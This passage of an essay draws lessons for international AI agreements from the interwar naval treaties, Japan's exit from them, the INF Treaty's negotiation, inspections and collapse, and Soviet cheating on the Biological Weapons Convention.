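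A cap on training runs would similarly push AI companies towards whatever it did not restrict, such as better algorithms or more computing power for running existing models. The cap's value would depend on how dangerous those alternatives were. A shift towards medical applications would be welcome, but if companies used existing models to automate AI research, the cap might leave the world little safer. An agreement would therefore need regular reviews. The naval treaty provided for one after eight years, in case technology changed.

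### Why Japan left

The Japanese navy was divided from the start. Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, thought a sovereign country was entitled to equality and that 60% was a humiliation. Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer's book, describes him in tears on the day Japan accepted it, shouting that "war with America starts now". Kato Tomosaburo overruled him but died in 1923, the year Japan adopted a defence policy that named the United States as its most likely enemy and called a clash inevitable.

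The London treaty made the split worse. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted a 60% ratio in heavy cruisers, with the United States promising to delay some of its own, and a smaller submarine fleet than the navy wanted. In November 1930 a gunman fatally wounded him. Opponents of naval limits gradually took control and forced out the officers who had supported them. Japan gave its two years' notice in December 1934, and its delegates walked out of another London conference on 15 January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they would win a new race.

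An equal ratio would have removed Kato Kanji's strongest grievance, but it probably would not have saved the treaty. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and the Depression strengthened the militarists at home. Japan's government planned to dominate China and wanted a navy that could keep the United States out. The treaty had suited Japan as long as its leaders wanted to save money and get on with the Americans. An AI agreement would face the same danger in both the United States and China, since a president or general secretary can sign terms that a successor opposes.

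Stopping construction also had drawbacks for the stronger powers. The British admiral David Beatty warned that idle shipyards would lose the ability to build large warships. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the treaty system made Britain and the United States too slow to rearm in the 1930s. Companies that paused AI development could likewise lose staff and skills, but if they kept their chips, they could restart much faster than a shipyard.

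### NATO's decision to deploy and negotiate

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any city in western Europe. NATO had no similar missile there. In December 1979 it decided to deploy 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime.

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Moscow refused to trade hundreds of missiles already in place for ones that NATO had not yet deployed. It also had a good reason to wait, because huge protests in western Europe might have stopped the deployment without any Soviet concessions. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise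 that would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, but neither government accepted it.

The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power that March. At first he would accept a deal on these missiles only if the United States also limited its work on missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in December.

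The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty let both countries keep the missiles' nuclear warheads and guidance systems.

### Western pressure or Gorbachev's own aims

People who credit the deployment point out that Moscow rejected the zero option in 1981 and accepted a broader version six years later, once the American missiles were in place. The Pershings could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, but SS-20s could not reach Washington, so eliminating both was a good deal for Moscow even though it had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev later compared the Pershings to a pistol held to the Soviet Union's head.

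Others credit Gorbachev. The deployment first led to a walkout, and earlier Soviet leaders had refused the terms and inspections he accepted. He wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on the civilian economy, which required better relations with the West. He even gave up the SS-23, a missile that Soviet generals said had too short a range for the treaty to cover.

The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so he cannot have caused the walkout to end. But pressure alone does not explain why he conceded so much, especially why he gave up the link to missile defence and got nothing in return. The American missiles gave him something to gain from a deal, and his own plans made him willing to make the concessions it required. Without the deployment he might still have withdrawn some SS-20s,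 as he later withdrew troops from eastern Europe, but the United States would have had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade.

The 1987 treaty moderately supports Simon Goldstein and Salib's argument, because NATO had said from the start that it would limit its deployment if it got a deal. The permanent chip controls that Senator Scott wants include no similar offer to China. The timing is less encouraging, since eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty, and the United States may be only months ahead in AI. Success also depended on a change of leader in Moscow, which NATO could not have planned.

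### Monitors at the factory gate

A factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled SS-20s and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The lowest stages of the two missiles looked much alike from the outside. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and checked everything leaving it that was large enough to be a banned missile. They could measure and X-ray the SS-25's containers but did not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. Each side could also visit other declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

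This arrangement revealed much less than a tour of the production line would have. Similar monitors would suit chip factories better than data centres, whose products leave as data over a cable. The INF Treaty was also easier to check than a limit on training would be, since it banned every missile of a certain type and finding a single one proved a violation. Finding an AI chip would not prove that anyone had broken a training limit.

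Both countries could tolerate some uncertainty because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance of power much. Governments would want far more certainty from an AI treaty, because a hidden project to build superintelligence might change that balance a lot.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but a government that suspects another of cheating can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in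 Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. At that time the Soviet government was also destroying missiles in front of American inspectors under the 1987 treaty. Inspection probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since missiles are much easier to count than germs, but the contrast shows that a government's conduct under one treaty proves little about its conduct under another. Limits on AI research would be closer to the biological case, because small groups can also do the research.

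### The end of the missile treaty

The inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range by exploiting an exception for testing sea-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. They said it had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied this and accused the United States of other violations, including installing launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

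Permanent monitors at Votkinsk might not have helped, because a different company developed the 9M729. American intelligence detected the tests anyway, but Russia still did not comply. The treaty had a commission for discussing complaints but no agreed penalty for violations. After years of argument, the United States withdrew in August 2019, which also freed Russia from the treaty. Within three weeks, the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

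China's absence from the treaty gave Washington another reason to leave. In 2017 Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that the treaty would have banned about 95% of China's missiles if China had joined. The treaty also had never covered missiles on ships and aircraft, and in 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea had fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria, some 1,500 kilometres away. A limit between two rivals had worked well in 1987, when they owned nearly all the missiles that mattered, but thirty years later it restrained them while China built missiles without any such limit.
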